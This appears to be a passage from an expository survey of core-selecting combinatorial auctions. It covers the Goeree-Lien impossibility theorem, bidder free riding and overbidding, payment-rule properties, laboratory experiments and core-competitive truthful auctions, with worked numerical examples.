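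Segal and Whinston, in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, connect a wide class of bargaining failures to the marginal core, which is like the core except that only groups leaving out a single participant may object. One of their conditions for impossibility is that, with positive probability, the marginal core contains more than one division of payoffs. If a seller has a cost of 4 and a buyer has a value of 10, any price from 4 to 10 gives such a division. The buyer does best at 4 and the seller at 10, so no price is best for both. Bidders have the same conflict when the Vickrey outcome is outside the core.

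### What each assumption contributes

Independence means that a bidder can't infer anything about its rivals' values from its own. In the proof, a bidder at t who imitates a bidder at s therefore faces the same distribution of rival bids as that bidder does. Without independence, U(s) would be an average over a different distribution from the one the bidder at t faces, and the comparison would no longer hold. Proofs about dominant strategies don't need this assumption because they compare a bidder's reports while holding its rivals' reports fixed.

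The theorem is also consistent with Day and Milgrom's equilibria, in which core-selecting auctions reach the true core. In those equilibria, bidders know one another's values and can adjust their bids to the exact profile of values.

Convexity ensures that a bidder's payoff at one valuation determines its payoffs at the others. Goeree and Lien describe each bidder by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called its type, and assume that the value of every package is a convex function of the type. The expected payoff from any fixed bid is therefore convex. The bidder's equilibrium payoff is the highest of these, so it is also convex, and a convex function can be recovered from its value at one point by adding up its slopes. Vijay Krishna and Eliot Maenner proved the general result in 2001, and Steven Williams had shown in 1999 that a smoothness condition can replace convexity. As in Holmström's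 theorem, gaps between the possible values can allow other payments.

The starting point U(0) = 0 comes from the type with value zero. Suppose instead that a seller has one item and one bidder, whose value is always between 4 and 10. The Vickrey rule charges this bidder nothing. A fixed price of 4 is also efficient, truthful and in the core, but it lowers the bidder's payoff by 4 at every value. If the bidder's value could be anywhere from 0 to 10, a fixed price of 4 would sometimes prevent a sale.

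### Correlated values

In *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel and Baranov (2010) question whether it is realistic to assume independent values. Two local bidders in a spectrum auction might plan to use the same technology in different regions, so a high value for one would suggest a high value for the other. In their model, the local bidders' values are identical with some probability and otherwise independent, and the local bidders do not know which case they are in. The global bidder's value is independent of both.

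When the locals' values are always identical, the proxy auction has an equilibrium that reaches the true core. If both locals value an item at 6 and the global bidder's value is 9, all three bid honestly and each local pays 4.5. Under the Vickrey rule, each local would pay 3, and these payments are outside the core.

To see why a local has no reason to shade its bid, suppose the global bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 20, and local 1 bids 4 instead of 6 while local 2 still bids 6.

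| Global bidder's value | Effect on local 1 of bidding 4 instead of 6 |
|---|---|
| Below 8 | None: it pays half the global bidder's value either way |
| 8 to 10 | It pays 4 instead of 4 to 5, saving 0.5 on average |
| 10 to 12 | It loses the item, giving up 0.5 on average |
| Above 12 | None: it loses either way |

The saving and the loss are equally likely and cancel out, so the lower bid brings no gain. Bidding above 6 can only make local 1 win at a price above its value.

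In this equilibrium a local with value 6 expects a payoff of 1.8, compared with 2.7 under the Vickrey rule, even though both auctions are efficient. This difference would be impossible if values were independent. It arises here because a local with value 6 who bids as if its value were 4 faces another local who bids 6, while a local whose value is 4 faces one who bids 4.

This way around the impossibility has two weaknesses. The same auction has other equilibria, including one in which one local bids its true value and the other bids zero. If the locals value their items at 6 each and the global bidder values the pair at 9, the global bidder then wins, although the locals' combined value is higher. Honest bidding also depends on the locals' values being perfectly correlated. When those values are only sometimes identical, Ausubel and Baranov find that locals bid below their values in the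 proxy auction, and those with the lowest values may bid zero. They analyse four core-selecting rules, so it remains open whether some other auction could reach the true core when values are partly correlated.

### Market-clearing prices

Goeree and Lien draw two corollaries from their theorem. If every additive valuation is possible, a core-selecting auction exists exactly when the items are substitutes for every bidder at every possible valuation. Ausubel and Milgrom found the same condition for the Vickrey rule. Even when it holds, an auction whose payoffs differ from those of the Vickrey rule produces outcomes outside the true core at some profiles, as the first-price auction does.

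The other corollary concerns auctions designed to find a market-clearing price for each item. Such prices always give a core outcome, so an auction that reaches them in equilibrium at every profile must also give the Vickrey payoffs. The lowest market-clearing prices give those payoffs when each bidder wants only one item, but they may not when bidders want several, even if the items are substitutes.

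Suppose two bidders compete for four identical items, and each values its first item at about 10, its second at about 8, its third at about 6 and its fourth at about 4. The efficient allocation gives each bidder two items. If one bidder were absent, the other would also get a third and a fourth item, worth 6 + 4 = 10 to it, so each bidder pays 10 under the Vickrey rule, or 5 per item. At a price of 5, however, both bidders would want a third item, so the market clears only at a price of at least 6.

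The same gap appears for any even number of items, starting at four, if two nearly equal bidders split them and each further item is worth less than the last. The Vickrey price per item is the average value of the additional items the other bidder could have had. A market-clearing price must be at least the value of the first of these, which is the highest. Bidders would therefore earn less than their Vickrey payoffs at many profiles and never more. The theorem rules this out, so no auction in this market can reach market-clearing prices in equilibrium at every profile.

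A small change to the example shows how a bidder could manipulate such an auction. Suppose bidder 1's values are 10% higher, at 11, 8.8, 6.6 and 4.4. Each bidder should still get two items, but the lowest market-clearing price is now 6.6, because bidder 1 would want a third item at any lower price. If bidder 1 claims that a third item is worth only 6, the price falls to 6 and bidder 1 saves 1.2 on the two items it wins.

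This affects the simultaneous ascending auction, a common format in which the prices of all items rise during the same period. If bidders always bid for the items they like best at current prices, the auction ends at approximately market-clearing prices. Goeree and Lien conclude that such straightforward bidding cannot be an equilibrium for all possible values.

### The dominant-strategy version, and bidders who react to prices

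Prasad and colleagues credit the impossibility to Goeree and Lien and also to Othman and Sandholm, but Othman and Sandholm took it from Goeree and Lien, and their own theorem is positive. Prasad and colleagues state the impossibility for dominant strategies and unrestricted valuations, the setting of the direct proof. This version makes no assumptions about probabilities or independence, but it requires stronger incentives from the auction.

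Othman and Sandholm drop the assumption that bidders play an equilibrium. In each round of their auction, the auctioneer computes a core outcome for the current bids and quotes every bidder a price for each package it is losing. The price is at least the bidder's current bid and at most the highest bid it could make without changing the result. A bidder that would be better off buying the package at the quoted price raises its bid.

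In their example, two locals value one item each at 9 and a global bidder values the pair at 15. The locals first bid 5 each, so the global bidder wins with a bid of 15. Under a rule that charges the smallest core payment, it pays 10. Neither local would buy the pair for 10, but each receives a quote of 5 for its own item. At that price each would gain 4, so they raise their bids until together they can beat the global bidder.

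Othman and Sandholm prove that this process eventually stops if bids rise in fixed steps and, whenever any bidders would gain at their quoted prices, there is a positive chance that one of them raises its bid. Revenue is then at least the smallest total payment in the true core minus one step per bidder. Bidders need to know only their own values and the quoted prices.

The theorem doesn't contradict Goeree and Lien's because it assumes that bidders behave in a certain way, whereas theirs requires that behaviour to be in each bidder's interest. Othman and Sandholm argue that a losing bidder that raises its bid will either win at a price it likes or be no worse off. But this compares raising the bid only with continuing to lose. If local 1 expects local 2 to keep raising its bid to 9, local 1 can stop just above 6 and let local 2 pay more of the total.

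## 2010–2022: How bidders respond when core payments are not truthful

When items are complements and bidders' values are private and independent, no auction reaches the core for the true values at every profile. How close a particular rule comes depends on what bidders do when honest bidding is no longer their best choice. Most research uses a market with two local bidders and one global bidder, because larger markets are hard to solve.

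### Free riding between the local bidders

Goeree and Lien derived an equilibrium of the Vickrey-nearest rule for values that are independent and uniform, between 0 and 1 for each local bidder and between 0 and 2 for the global bidder. The global bidder bids its true value, because when it wins it pays the local bidders' total bid, which it cannot influence.

Suppose local 1 has value v₁ and bids b₁, local 2 bids b₂, and local 1 considers raising its bid by a small amount e. This has two effects:

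- The higher bid may turn a loss into a win. This happens if the global bid is above the locals' old total but not above their new one, which has probability e/2. Local 1 then pays its whole bid and earns v₁ − b₁, so the expected gain is (e/2)(v₁ − b₁).
- If the locals were winning anyway, local 1 may pay more. Its payment rises by e/2 if the global bid is between b₁ and b₁ + b₂, which has probability b₂/2. Below b₁, local 2's Vickrey payment is already zero, so a higher b₁ changes nothing. Averaged over local 2's possible bids, the expected cost is (e/4)E[b₂].

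At the best bid the gain and the cost are equal, so

v₁ − b₁ = ½E[b₂].

Local 1 therefore bids a fixed amount, α, below its value, or zero if its value is below α. If both locals do this, each local's average bid is (1 − α)²/2. Since α is half the average bid, α = (1 − α)²/4, which gives α = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17.

Goeree and Lien describe this as free riding. The local bidders must together outbid the global bidder, and each would rather the other contributed more of the total.

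Take values of 0.6 and 0.7 for the locals, a scaled-down version of the running example. They bid about 0.43 and 0.53, a total of 0.96. The result depends on the global bidder's value:

| Global bidder's value | Who should win | Who wins | Total payment | In the core for the true values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Locals | Locals | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1.1 | Locals | Global bidder | 0.96 | No, the wrong side wins |
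| 1.5 | Global bidder | Global bidder | 0.96 | No, the locals would have paid up to 1.3 |

Averaged over all values in this market, the Vickrey-nearest rule produces 98% of the Vickrey rule's total value and 91% of its revenue. Goeree and Lien also measure how far outcomes are from the true core, using the amounts by which groups fall short of their coalitional values. By this measure, the average distance is 26% greater under the Vickrey-nearest rule than under the Vickrey rule, even though the Vickrey-nearest rule was designed to produce core outcomes.

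The Vickrey outcome is outside the core when the locals win, because they pay too little. Under the Vickrey-nearest rule, winning locals always pay at least the global bidder's honest bid, so those outcomes are in the true core. But when the global bidder wins, it pays the total of the locals' two shaded bids, which is less than the locals would have been willing to pay. The global bidder should win half the time, but shading raises this to about 66%, so the Vickrey-nearest outcome is outside the true core at about 66% of profiles, compared with 50% for the Vickrey outcome.

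The local bidders still shade by a constant amount if their values follow another distribution, as long as the global bidder's value is uniform. Goeree and Lien note that some distributions give worse results than these.

### When the locals' values are correlated

Ausubel and Baranov independently solved the same market, both in its original form and with their model of correlated values, in which the locals' values are sometimes identical. They compared the Vickrey rule with several core-selecting rules, including a nearest-bid rule, which picks the minimum-revenue core payments closest to the winners' bids. Their results for pay-as-bid are numerical approximations.

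| Rule | Revenue if values are never identical | Revenue if identical half the time | Revenue if always identical | How often the right side wins, in the same three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 0.583 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Proxy auction | 0.536 | 0.585 | 0.667 | 87%, 93%, 100% |
| Vickrey-nearest | 0.533 | 0.520 | 0.519 | 84%, 84%, 83% |
| Nearest-bid | 0.500 | 0.452 | 0.417 | 81%, 77%, 75% |
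| Pay-as-bid | 0.547 | 0.541 | 0.541 | 88%, 90%, 90% |

The Vickrey-nearest rule picks the side with the higher value only 84% of the time when values are independent, yet it achieves 98% of the possible value. Most of its mistakes occur when the two sides' values are close, so they lose little value.

Correlation lowers Vickrey revenue because the locals more often both have high values, and each local's high bid then makes the other's Vickrey payment small. In the proxy auction, correlation reduces free riding. The two locals split the payment equally unless one bids less than half of it, in which case that local pays its full bid and the other pays the rest. A local's bid therefore affects its payment only if it is the lower bidder.

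With independent values, a local with value v bids 1 + ln v in the proxy auction, or zero if v is below about 0.37. A local with a value of 0.9 bids 0.89 because it expects to be the higher bidder. A local with a value of 0.5 bids only 0.31, hoping that the other local will cover the difference. Ryuji Sano independently found the same equilibrium in 2010. When values are likely to be identical, a local with a low value expects the other local to bid low too, so it has less to gain by bidding below its value.

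In Ausubel and Baranov's formulas, the proxy auction raises more revenue than the Vickrey rule once the probability of identical values exceeds about 28%. For the Vickrey-nearest rule, the threshold is about 78%. Ausubel and Baranov expect substantial correlation in spectrum auctions and, unlike Goeree and Lien, conclude that policymakers may have good reasons to choose a core-selecting rule.

That conclusion relies mainly on revenue, and higher revenue does not mean that more outcomes are in the true core. When the locals' values are always identical, each bids two thirds of its value under the Vickrey-nearest rule. Revenue is then slightly higher than under the Vickrey rule, but the locals win only a third of the time, and only those outcomes are in the true core. The proxy auction's outcome is in the true core at about 37% of profiles when the values are independent and 43% when they are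 identical half the time. It exceeds the Vickrey rule's 50% only when the values are always identical. All three bidders then bid truthfully, and every outcome is in the true core.

Goeree and Lien's revenue ranking also depends on how strong the locals are. If the locals' values average two thirds instead of one half, both the proxy auction and the Vickrey-nearest rule raise more revenue than the Vickrey rule at every level of correlation, including when values are independent. If their values average one third, the Vickrey rule's revenue advantage grows.

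### Bidding above one's value

Bidders may also have reasons to bid more than their true values. In *Nash Equilibria of Sealed-Bid Combinatorial Auctions* (2014), Beck and Ott study bidders who know one another's values. They had shown in earlier work that core-selecting auctions can have equilibria in which every bid is at or above the bidder's value and the outcome is in the true core.

The running example, with values of 6, 7 and 9, has such an equilibrium. The locals bid honestly and the global bidder bids 13. If the seller breaks the tie in favour of the locals, they win and pay 6 and 7. Neither local can pay less and still win, and the global bidder would have to pay 13 to win a pair it values at 9. The payments are in the true core, though they leave the locals with no profit.

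Other equilibria are much worse for the seller. Suppose the global bidder bids 20 and both locals bid zero. The global bidder wins and pays nothing, and neither local can profitably outbid it alone. This outcome is in the core for the reported values, even though the items go to the side that values them less.

Beck and Ott prove that under any rule that selects bidder-optimal core outcomes, almost any outcome can arise in some equilibrium, provided that no valuable item goes unsold and no participant loses money. They caution against drawing conclusions about a rule from one equilibrium.

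A bidder can also overbid on a package it does not expect to win to make someone else pay more. In the running example, the Vickrey-nearest rule charges the locals 4 and 5. Suppose local 1, which has no use for B, also bids 12 for the pair AB. The locals' separate bids still win, since 6 + 7 = 13. But without local 2, the best use of the items would appear to be worth 12, so local 2 must pay at least 12 − 6 = 6. The Vickrey payments become 2 and 6, and the rule charges 2.5 and 6.5, so local 1 pays 1.5 less than before.

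This is risky when values are private. If local 2's value were 5, the separate bids would total only 11, so local 1 would win both items with its bid of 12 and pay 9 for a pair worth 6 to it.

### When a higher winning bid lowers its own price

Bidders who want only one package and can bid only on that package cannot use this trick, but they can sometimes lower their payment by raising their winning bid. In *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2018), Bosshard, Wang and Seuken call a rule non-decreasing if a higher bid never lowers the bidder's own payment, and show that the Vickrey-nearest rule lacks this property.

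An example with ten bidders and four items shows how this happens:

| Bidders | Package and bid |
|---|---|
| Winners 1, 2, 3 and 4 | A, B, C and D respectively, at 10 each |
| Four losers | AC, AD, BC and BD, at 10 each |
| Another loser | AB, at 14 |
| Another loser | A, at 6 |

The losing bids for AC and BD total 20, as do those for AD and BC, so the winners must pay a total of at least 20. To keep the total at 20 while covering each of these four bids, winners 1 and 2 must each pay t, and winners 3 and 4 must each pay 10 − t. The Vickrey payments are 6, 4, 0 and 0, and the closest payments of this form are 7.5, 7.5, 2.5 and 2.5.

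Now winner 1 raises its bid for A from 10 to 12. Winner 2's Vickrey payment falls from 4 to 2, because the bid of 14 for AB now exceeds winner 1's bid by only 2. The other Vickrey payments stay the same. The closest payments become 7, 7, 3 and 3, so winner 1 saves 0.5 by bidding more. Lowering winner 2's reference point also lowers winner 1's payment, because the core conditions link the two.

The example needs four winners because, when each bidder wants one known package, the rule is non-decreasing with three or fewer winners. The rule is also non-decreasing when one core constraint implies all the others. Fritsch and colleagues show how to recognise some of these cases from the packages alone, before any bids arrive. One constraint is enough if at most two bidders can ever win together. It is also enough if the bidders can be divided into groups so that packages within a group never overlap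 and packages from different groups always do. The market with any number of local bidders and one global bidder who wants everything meets this second condition.

Some other rules are always non-decreasing for single-package bidders. Evangelos Markakis and Artem Tsikiridis proved this in 2019 for the rule that picks the minimum-revenue core payments closest to zero and the rule that picks those closest to the bids. Fritsch and colleagues proved it for the proxy payments and for proportional payments, which charge every winner the same fraction of its bid.

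The guarantee for proportional payments fails when bidders can bid on several packages. Suppose bidder 1 bids 12 for A and 18 for AB, and bidder 2 bids 9 for B. Bidder 1 wins A and bidder 2 wins B. Bidder 2 must pay at least 18 − 12 = 6, two thirds of its bid. Bidder 1 therefore also pays two thirds, or 8. If bidder 1 raises its bid for A to 15, bidder 2 needs to pay only 3, a third of its bid, and bidder 1's payment falls to 5.

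Fritsch and colleagues also prove that if each bidder wants one known package and the rule is core-selecting and non-decreasing, overbidding never helps. If an honest bid would win, a higher one wins the same package at the same price or more. A bidder whose honest bid would lose can win only by bidding above its value, and it gains nothing because it must pay at least the smallest bid that would have won. Bidders still have an incentive to shade their bids, which is why the locals still free ride.

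In 2011 Sano showed that, for single-package bidders, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the proxy auction or under bidder-optimal core-selecting rules only if a restrictive "triangular" condition holds.

To see why such cases are rare, suppose the seller knows which packages bidders want but cannot rule out any values. If two bidders' packages both overlap a third bidder's package but not each other, these three are in the position of the locals and the global bidder when everyone else's values are zero. Some profile then gives one of them a reason to shade. If no such trio exists, the bidders separate into groups in which every two bidders' packages overlap. Each group then has a single winner, who pays the group's second-highest bid, and honest bidding is optimal.

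### Searching for better rules by computer

Every rule leaves some incentive to misreport in general, so one approach is to compute equilibria for many rules and compare the results. In *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, Bünz, Lubin and Seuken used a program that finds Bayesian equilibria to evaluate 366 rules in 31 settings. Some rules beat the Vickrey-nearest rule, and the best of these were "large-style" rules, which give bidders with large values better incentives.

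The proxy auction shows a similar pattern in Ausubel and Baranov's model. Locals with high values bid close to their true values, while those with low values bid far below theirs. With independent values, the proxy auction picks the right side 87% of the time, compared with 84% for the Vickrey-nearest rule, and raises slightly more revenue.

### What people do in the laboratory

Equilibrium calculations assume that bidders can work out their best strategies, which is hard even with three bidders. Marszalec (2016), in *Auctions For Complements*, tested whether students at Oxford could do so. Each of the four main sessions had 18 to 30 participants, who played ten paid rounds under each rule with randomly changing partners and no communication. The locals' values were uniform between 0 and 100 and the global bidder's between 0 and 200, which matches the theoretical model with every value multiplied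 by 100.

In two of the sessions, participants could bid above their values. Those two sessions produced 140 auctions for each rule, and a further experiment produced 140 more for the reference rule with equal shares. In the table, efficiency is the value of the chosen allocation as a percentage of the highest possible value. The equilibrium revenues are Ausubel and Baranov's figures for independent values, multiplied by 100.

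| Rule | Average revenue | Equilibrium revenue | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 67.6 | 58.3 | 88.9% |
| Pay-as-bid | 91.5 | 54.7 | 97.5% |
| Nearest-bid | 68.2 | 50.0 | 97.7% |
| Reference rule, equal shares | 77.0 | 53.6 | 94.9% |
| Reference rule, 75% and 25% shares | 71.1 | Not available | 95.1% |

Marszalec calls the third rule Vickrey-nearest, but his version allows negative Vickrey payments as reference points, so it is the same as Ausubel and Baranov's nearest-bid rule. With equal shares, the reference rule and the proxy auction produce the same payments.

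Pay-as-bid raised significantly more revenue than every other rule, and its efficiency was about the same as that of the core-selecting rules. The other rules did not differ from one another in revenue by a statistically significant amount. The Vickrey rule should have been fully efficient but was the least efficient.

The Vickrey rule did badly because many locals bid far above their values. Of their 280 bids under this rule, 166 were above value and 79 exceeded it by more than 50. When Marszalec prohibited bids above value in the other two sessions, bids fell sharply under the Vickrey rule but barely changed under the other rules. He interprets the high bids as attempted collusion, since each local's bid lowers the other's price. In five auctions both locals bid the maximum of 200, and their average joint profit was 110, about twice the usual amount. Most attempts were less successful,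 and locals would have earned more on average by bidding their true values.

In Marszalec's experiments, bidders under the core-selecting rules neither bid their true values nor followed the equilibrium predictions. Local bidders usually bid more than the equilibrium amount. Across the rules for which theory predicts some zero bids, it predicted 100 in total. Marszalec observed only 38, and just three came from bidders who should have bid zero. Unlike the experiments by Cramton that Erdil and Klemperer cited, Marszalec's did not support truthful bidding, and his statistical tests reject it under every core-selecting rule he tried.

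*The Performance of Core-Selecting Auctions* (Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott, 2018) compared outcomes with the true core more directly. In its experiment, core-selecting auctions were about as efficient as the Vickrey auction, but they raised more revenue and produced core allocations more often. This was especially true with independent private values, where theory does not predict an advantage. Bidders shaded and overbid in the predicted directions, but less than predicted. In the market with two local bidders and one global bidder, less shading raises the global bidder's payment and makes the wrong side win less often, and both effects bring outcomes closer to the true core.

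Eiichiro Kazumori's *Core-Selecting Auctions* also compared the Vickrey auction with the clock-proxy auction, a core-selecting design in which a stage of rising prices precedes a proxy auction. According to Marszalec, the paper found that the clock-proxy auction performed better. Together, these experiments show core-selecting rules doing better against the Vickrey rule than Goeree and Lien's equilibrium suggests. But Marszalec's results show that part of this advantage can come from bidders' mistakes in the Vickrey auction.

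Missing bids are another problem in larger auctions. *Do core-selecting Combinatorial Clock Auctions always lead to high efficiency?* (Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf, 2013) reports an experiment modelled on spectrum sales in which participants bid on only a fraction of the packages they valued. The auctioneer can't consider bids that nobody submits, so the outcome can be outside the true core even if every submitted bid is honest.

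### Whether the problem shrinks with more bidders

In core-selecting auctions, the effect of additional bidders on the incentive to bid honestly depends on whether they compete for the same packages or for new ones. Honest bidding might be expected to become nearly optimal as bidders are added, because in many markets each participant has less influence on prices as their number grows.

The possible gain from lying shrinks when more bidders compete for each item. A bidder can save at most the difference between its payment and its Vickrey payment. Since its payment is at most its bid and its Vickrey payment is at least the highest losing bid for the same package, the gain is no larger than the gap between the two highest bids for that package. If n locals want the same item and have independent values uniform between 0 and 10, this gap averages 10/(n + 1) under honest bidding, which is 1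 with 9 locals and 0.1 with 99. Ausubel and Baranov similarly find that locals bid more aggressively when they have rivals for their own item, and that the range of values at which they bid zero disappears.

Adding new items along with the new bidders can have the opposite effect. Suppose k locals each want a different item and value it at 10, and a global bidder values all k items together at 5k. The locals win, and the Vickrey-nearest rule charges each of them 5. Each local's Vickrey payment is zero, because the other bidders' total value would be no higher if they could also have its item. Each local can therefore save up to 5, half its value, however large k is.

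Ausubel and Baranov solved a case with three locals, three items and a global bidder under proportional payments. Free riding was worse than with two locals, and both revenue and efficiency were lower relative to the Vickrey rule. Abhishek and Hajek's worst-case bound on how fast a winner's payment rises with its bid also grows with the number of winners. With ten winners the bound is 90%, close to the 100% rate of a pay-as-bid auction.

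## 2015–2019: Truthful auctions that give up efficiency

Under a core-selecting rule, the seller's revenue depends on how bidders act on their incentive to misreport. A seller can avoid this uncertainty by making truthful bidding a dominant strategy and giving up the guarantee that the items go to the bidders who value them most. The theorem that singles out the Vickrey rule applies only to efficient rules, so many other truthful rules become available, and some guarantee more revenue.

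Goel and colleagues proposed judging such rules against the smallest total payment in the core for the bidders' true values. They call an auction α-core-competitive if it is truthful and, at every profile,

revenue ≥ (smallest core revenue) / α.

A factor of 2, for example, means revenue is always at least half of the smallest core revenue. The Vickrey rule achieves a factor of 1 when items are substitutes. With complements, its revenue can be zero even when the smallest core revenue is large, so it has no finite factor.

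### One image or several text advertisements

Goel and colleagues studied auctions for a space on a web page that can hold either one image ad or up to k text ads. Each advertiser has one ad, and the seller knows whether it is image or text, so the only private information is what each advertiser would pay to have it shown. The running example fits this setting with k = 2 if the local bidders have text ads worth 6 and 7 and the global bidder has an image ad worth 9.

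Vickrey revenue can be very low here. Suppose ten text ads worth 1 each compete with an image worth 9. The text ads win, with a total value of 10. Without any one of them, the other nine would still be worth as much as the image, so each text advertiser pays nothing. The image advertiser would have paid up to 9, so the smallest core revenue is 9.

If the k best text ads are together worth more than the best image ad, the smallest core revenue is the larger of that image's value and k times the value of the best excluded text ad. If the image is worth more, the smallest core revenue is the larger of the second-best image's value and the total value of the k best text ads.

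In 1981, Roger Myerson described which auctions are truthful when each bidder's private information is a single number. In an auction without randomness, raising a bid must never turn a winner into a loser, and each winner must pay the lowest bid that would still have won. The rule for choosing winners therefore determines what they pay, so the designer only has to choose that rule.

### Choosing winners so that each text ad matters

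In the example with ten text ads, each advertiser could cut its bid almost to zero without making the text ads lose. Goel and colleagues prevented this by changing how the auction compares text ads with images. Let Φ be the most the seller could earn from the text ads by charging all the winners the same price. If the values in descending order are v₁, v₂ and so on, Φ is the largest of v₁, 2v₂, 3v₃, up to kvₖ. In the simplest version of their auction, the best image wins if its value is at least Φ. Otherwise the j best text ads win, where j is the largest number for which j·vⱼ is at least the image's value.

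With ten text ads worth 1 each, Φ is 10, so the text ads beat the image worth 9. If one text advertiser bid 0.9 or less, Φ would fall to 9, and the image would win because its value is at least Φ. Each text advertiser therefore pays 0.9, and the seller collects 9.

The same auction shows how giving up efficiency gets around the impossibility proof. That proof used three profiles at which any core-selecting rule must let both locals win:

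| Values of the two text ads and the image | Φ | Winner | Revenue | Smallest core revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7 and 9 | 12 | Both text ads | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 | 9 |
| 3, 7 and 9 | 7 | Image | 7 | 9 |
| 6, 4 and 9 | 8 | Image | 8 | 9 |

At values of 6, 7 and 9, the outcome is in the core. Under a core-selecting rule, local 1 could report 3, still win and pay at most 3. In this auction that report loses, so it doesn't limit what the seller can charge. The drawback is that the image also wins when local 1's true value is 3, even though the two text ads are worth 10 together and the image is worth only 9.

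This simple version works less well when the text ads have very unequal values. Suppose they are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/k, and the image is worth their sum, Hₖ, which grows roughly like the natural logarithm of k. The smallest core revenue is then Hₖ, or about 2.9 for k = 10, but Φ is only 1, so the image wins and pays 1.

Goel and colleagues improve the worst case by multiplying Φ by √(ln k) before comparing it with the image's value. A winning image then pays at least √(ln k) times Φ. The jth best text ad is worth at most Φ/j, so the k best are together worth at most Hₖ times Φ. Revenue therefore falls short by a factor of at most Hₖ/√(ln k), or about √(ln k). If the text ads win, they pay at least the image's value divided by √(ln k), so revenue again falls short by a factor of at most √(ln k).

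### Selling with a probability

Under these rules, an image worth far more than the price it has to beat pays no more than one worth slightly more. Goel and colleagues use randomness to collect more from valuable images:

- If the best image is worth at most 2Φ, the j best text ads win, where j is the largest number for which j·vⱼ is at least half the image's value. They pay at least half the image's value in total.
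- If the image is worth more than 2Φ, it wins with probability ln(value/Φ) / ln(ln k), or with certainty if this number is above 1. If it doesn't win, the space stays empty.

A higher bid now raises an image's chance of winning. Truthful payments charge for each increase in that chance at the bid where it occurs, so a bidder with a more valuable image pays more on average, up to the value at which the image is certain to win. With k = 1,000, the bidder for an image worth 7Φ pays about 3.3Φ on average, compared with 2.6Φ in the auction without randomness. But an image worth just over 2Φ wins only 36% of the time, and the space stays empty the rest of the time.

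The randomised auction's factor is the larger of 2 and 1.43 × ln(ln k). It improves on the deterministic auction only when k is enormous, because ln(ln k) and √(ln k) are close for ordinary values of k.

### What no truthful auction can do

These factors are the best possible, up to a constant, though the lower bound for deterministic auctions needs two extra assumptions. One is anonymity, meaning swapping two bidders' values swaps their results. The other is that lowering a losing bid never makes a winner lose.

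The proof starts with text ads worth 1, 1/2, down to 1/k, and two images worth √(ln k) each. If an image wins, its advertiser pays at most √(ln k). If that advertiser's value rises to ln k, its payment stays the same but the smallest core revenue rises to ln k, so the auction's revenue falls short of the core by a factor of √(ln k).

If text ads win instead, the proof changes their values one at a time, starting with the second ad and ending with the last. If an ad is winning when its turn comes, its value is raised to 1. If it is losing, its value is lowered to 0. Suppose the jth text ad is the last one raised. Just after that step, at most j text ads win. The jth would have won with a bid of 1/j, so it pays at most 1/j, and anonymity implies that all the winners pay the same. The seller therefore collects at most 1, but because of the two images, the smallest core revenue is at least √(ln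 k). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the two assumptions are common in such proofs but not harmless.

The lower bound for randomised auctions needs neither assumption. Goel and colleagues draw each text ad's value at random from 1, 1/2, down to 1/k. A price of 1/j sells to a given text advertiser with probability j/k, so each such price earns 1/k on average. A truthful auction in effect offers each bidder a price, possibly random, that does not depend on its own bid, so k text ads bring in at most 1 on average. The image's value is drawn in a similar way, so that it also brings in at most 1 on average. But the average smallest core revenue grows in proportion to ln(ln k), so some profile must have a gap at least that large.

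They also prove that an auction cannot do better than a factor proportional to ln k if it sells only to bidders who would win under the Vickrey rule. With the same random text values and an image ad worth half of Hₖ, the text ads together are almost always worth more than the image ad, so such an auction almost never sells to the image ad. The text ads still bring in only about 1, while the smallest core revenue is usually about half of Hₖ.

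### A truthful auction for any bidders who win or lose

In 2019 Markakis and Tsikiridis, in *On Core-selecting and Core-competitive Mechanisms for Binary Single-Parameter Auctions*, extended the approach well beyond advertising. Their auction works whenever each bidder either wins or loses, has one private number, and can be dropped from the winners without making the allocation infeasible. Bidders who each want one known package of items fit this description. With n bidders, the auction works as follows:

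1. Find the efficient allocation and the smallest core revenue, R.
2. Rank the winners by value, from highest to lowest. Find the largest k for which k times the kth value is at least R/Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.
3. Let only the top k win, and charge each the lowest bid with which it would still have won.

Revenue is at least R/Hₙ at every profile. Hₙ is between ln n and 1 + ln n, so it grows with the logarithm of the number of bidders.

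In Ausubel and Milgrom's sale of two licences, where all three bidders have a value of $2 billion, Vickrey revenue is zero and R is $2 billion. With three bidders, Hₙ is 11/6, so R/Hₙ is about $1.09 billion. The two bidders who each want one licence win, and each pays about $0.55 billion, the lowest bid with which it would still have won. Their payments add up to R/Hₙ, which exactly meets the guarantee. If one of them had valued its licence at $0.5 billion, it would have lost, and its licence would have gone unsold.

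The auction is truthful because, when each bidder has one private number, a higher winning bid never raises the smallest core revenue and can lower it. This property looks like a defect in core pricing. In a simplified version of an example by Markakis and Tsikiridis, one bidder bids 9.5 for A, a second bids 6 for B and a third bids 6 for C, while two others bid 15 each, one for AB and one for AC. The first three win, and the smallest core revenue is 20.5. If the winner of A raises its bid to 10, the smallest core revenue falls to 20, because the winners of B and C now have to pay only 5 each instead of 5.5. In the truthful auction, a winner who raises its bid therefore never makes the requirement in step 2 harder to meet, so it continues to win.

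The revenue guarantee follows from the same property. If a winner lowers its bid to the price it pays, R does not fall and the number of winners does not rise. A winning bid must still be at least R/Hₙ divided by the number of winners, so the winners together pay at least R/Hₙ.

### How the results fit together

A logarithmic factor is compatible with an earlier lower bound for deterministic auctions. In *Collusion-Resilient Revenue In Combinatorial Auctions*, Micali and Valiant (2007) compared revenue with the largest total value the bidders could create without the one who has the highest value. They proved that deterministic auctions can fall short of this target by a factor proportional to n, while their randomised truthful auction comes within a factor proportional to log n.

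That target is never lower than the smallest core revenue and can be much higher. If a seller can supply a digital product to everyone at no cost, the bidders do not compete and the smallest core revenue is zero, but Micali and Valiant's target is the total value of all the bidders except the highest. Their lower bound for deterministic auctions uses this case, so it does not apply when the target is core revenue. Core-competitiveness can also guarantee very little revenue, since giving the product away would satisfy it in this case.

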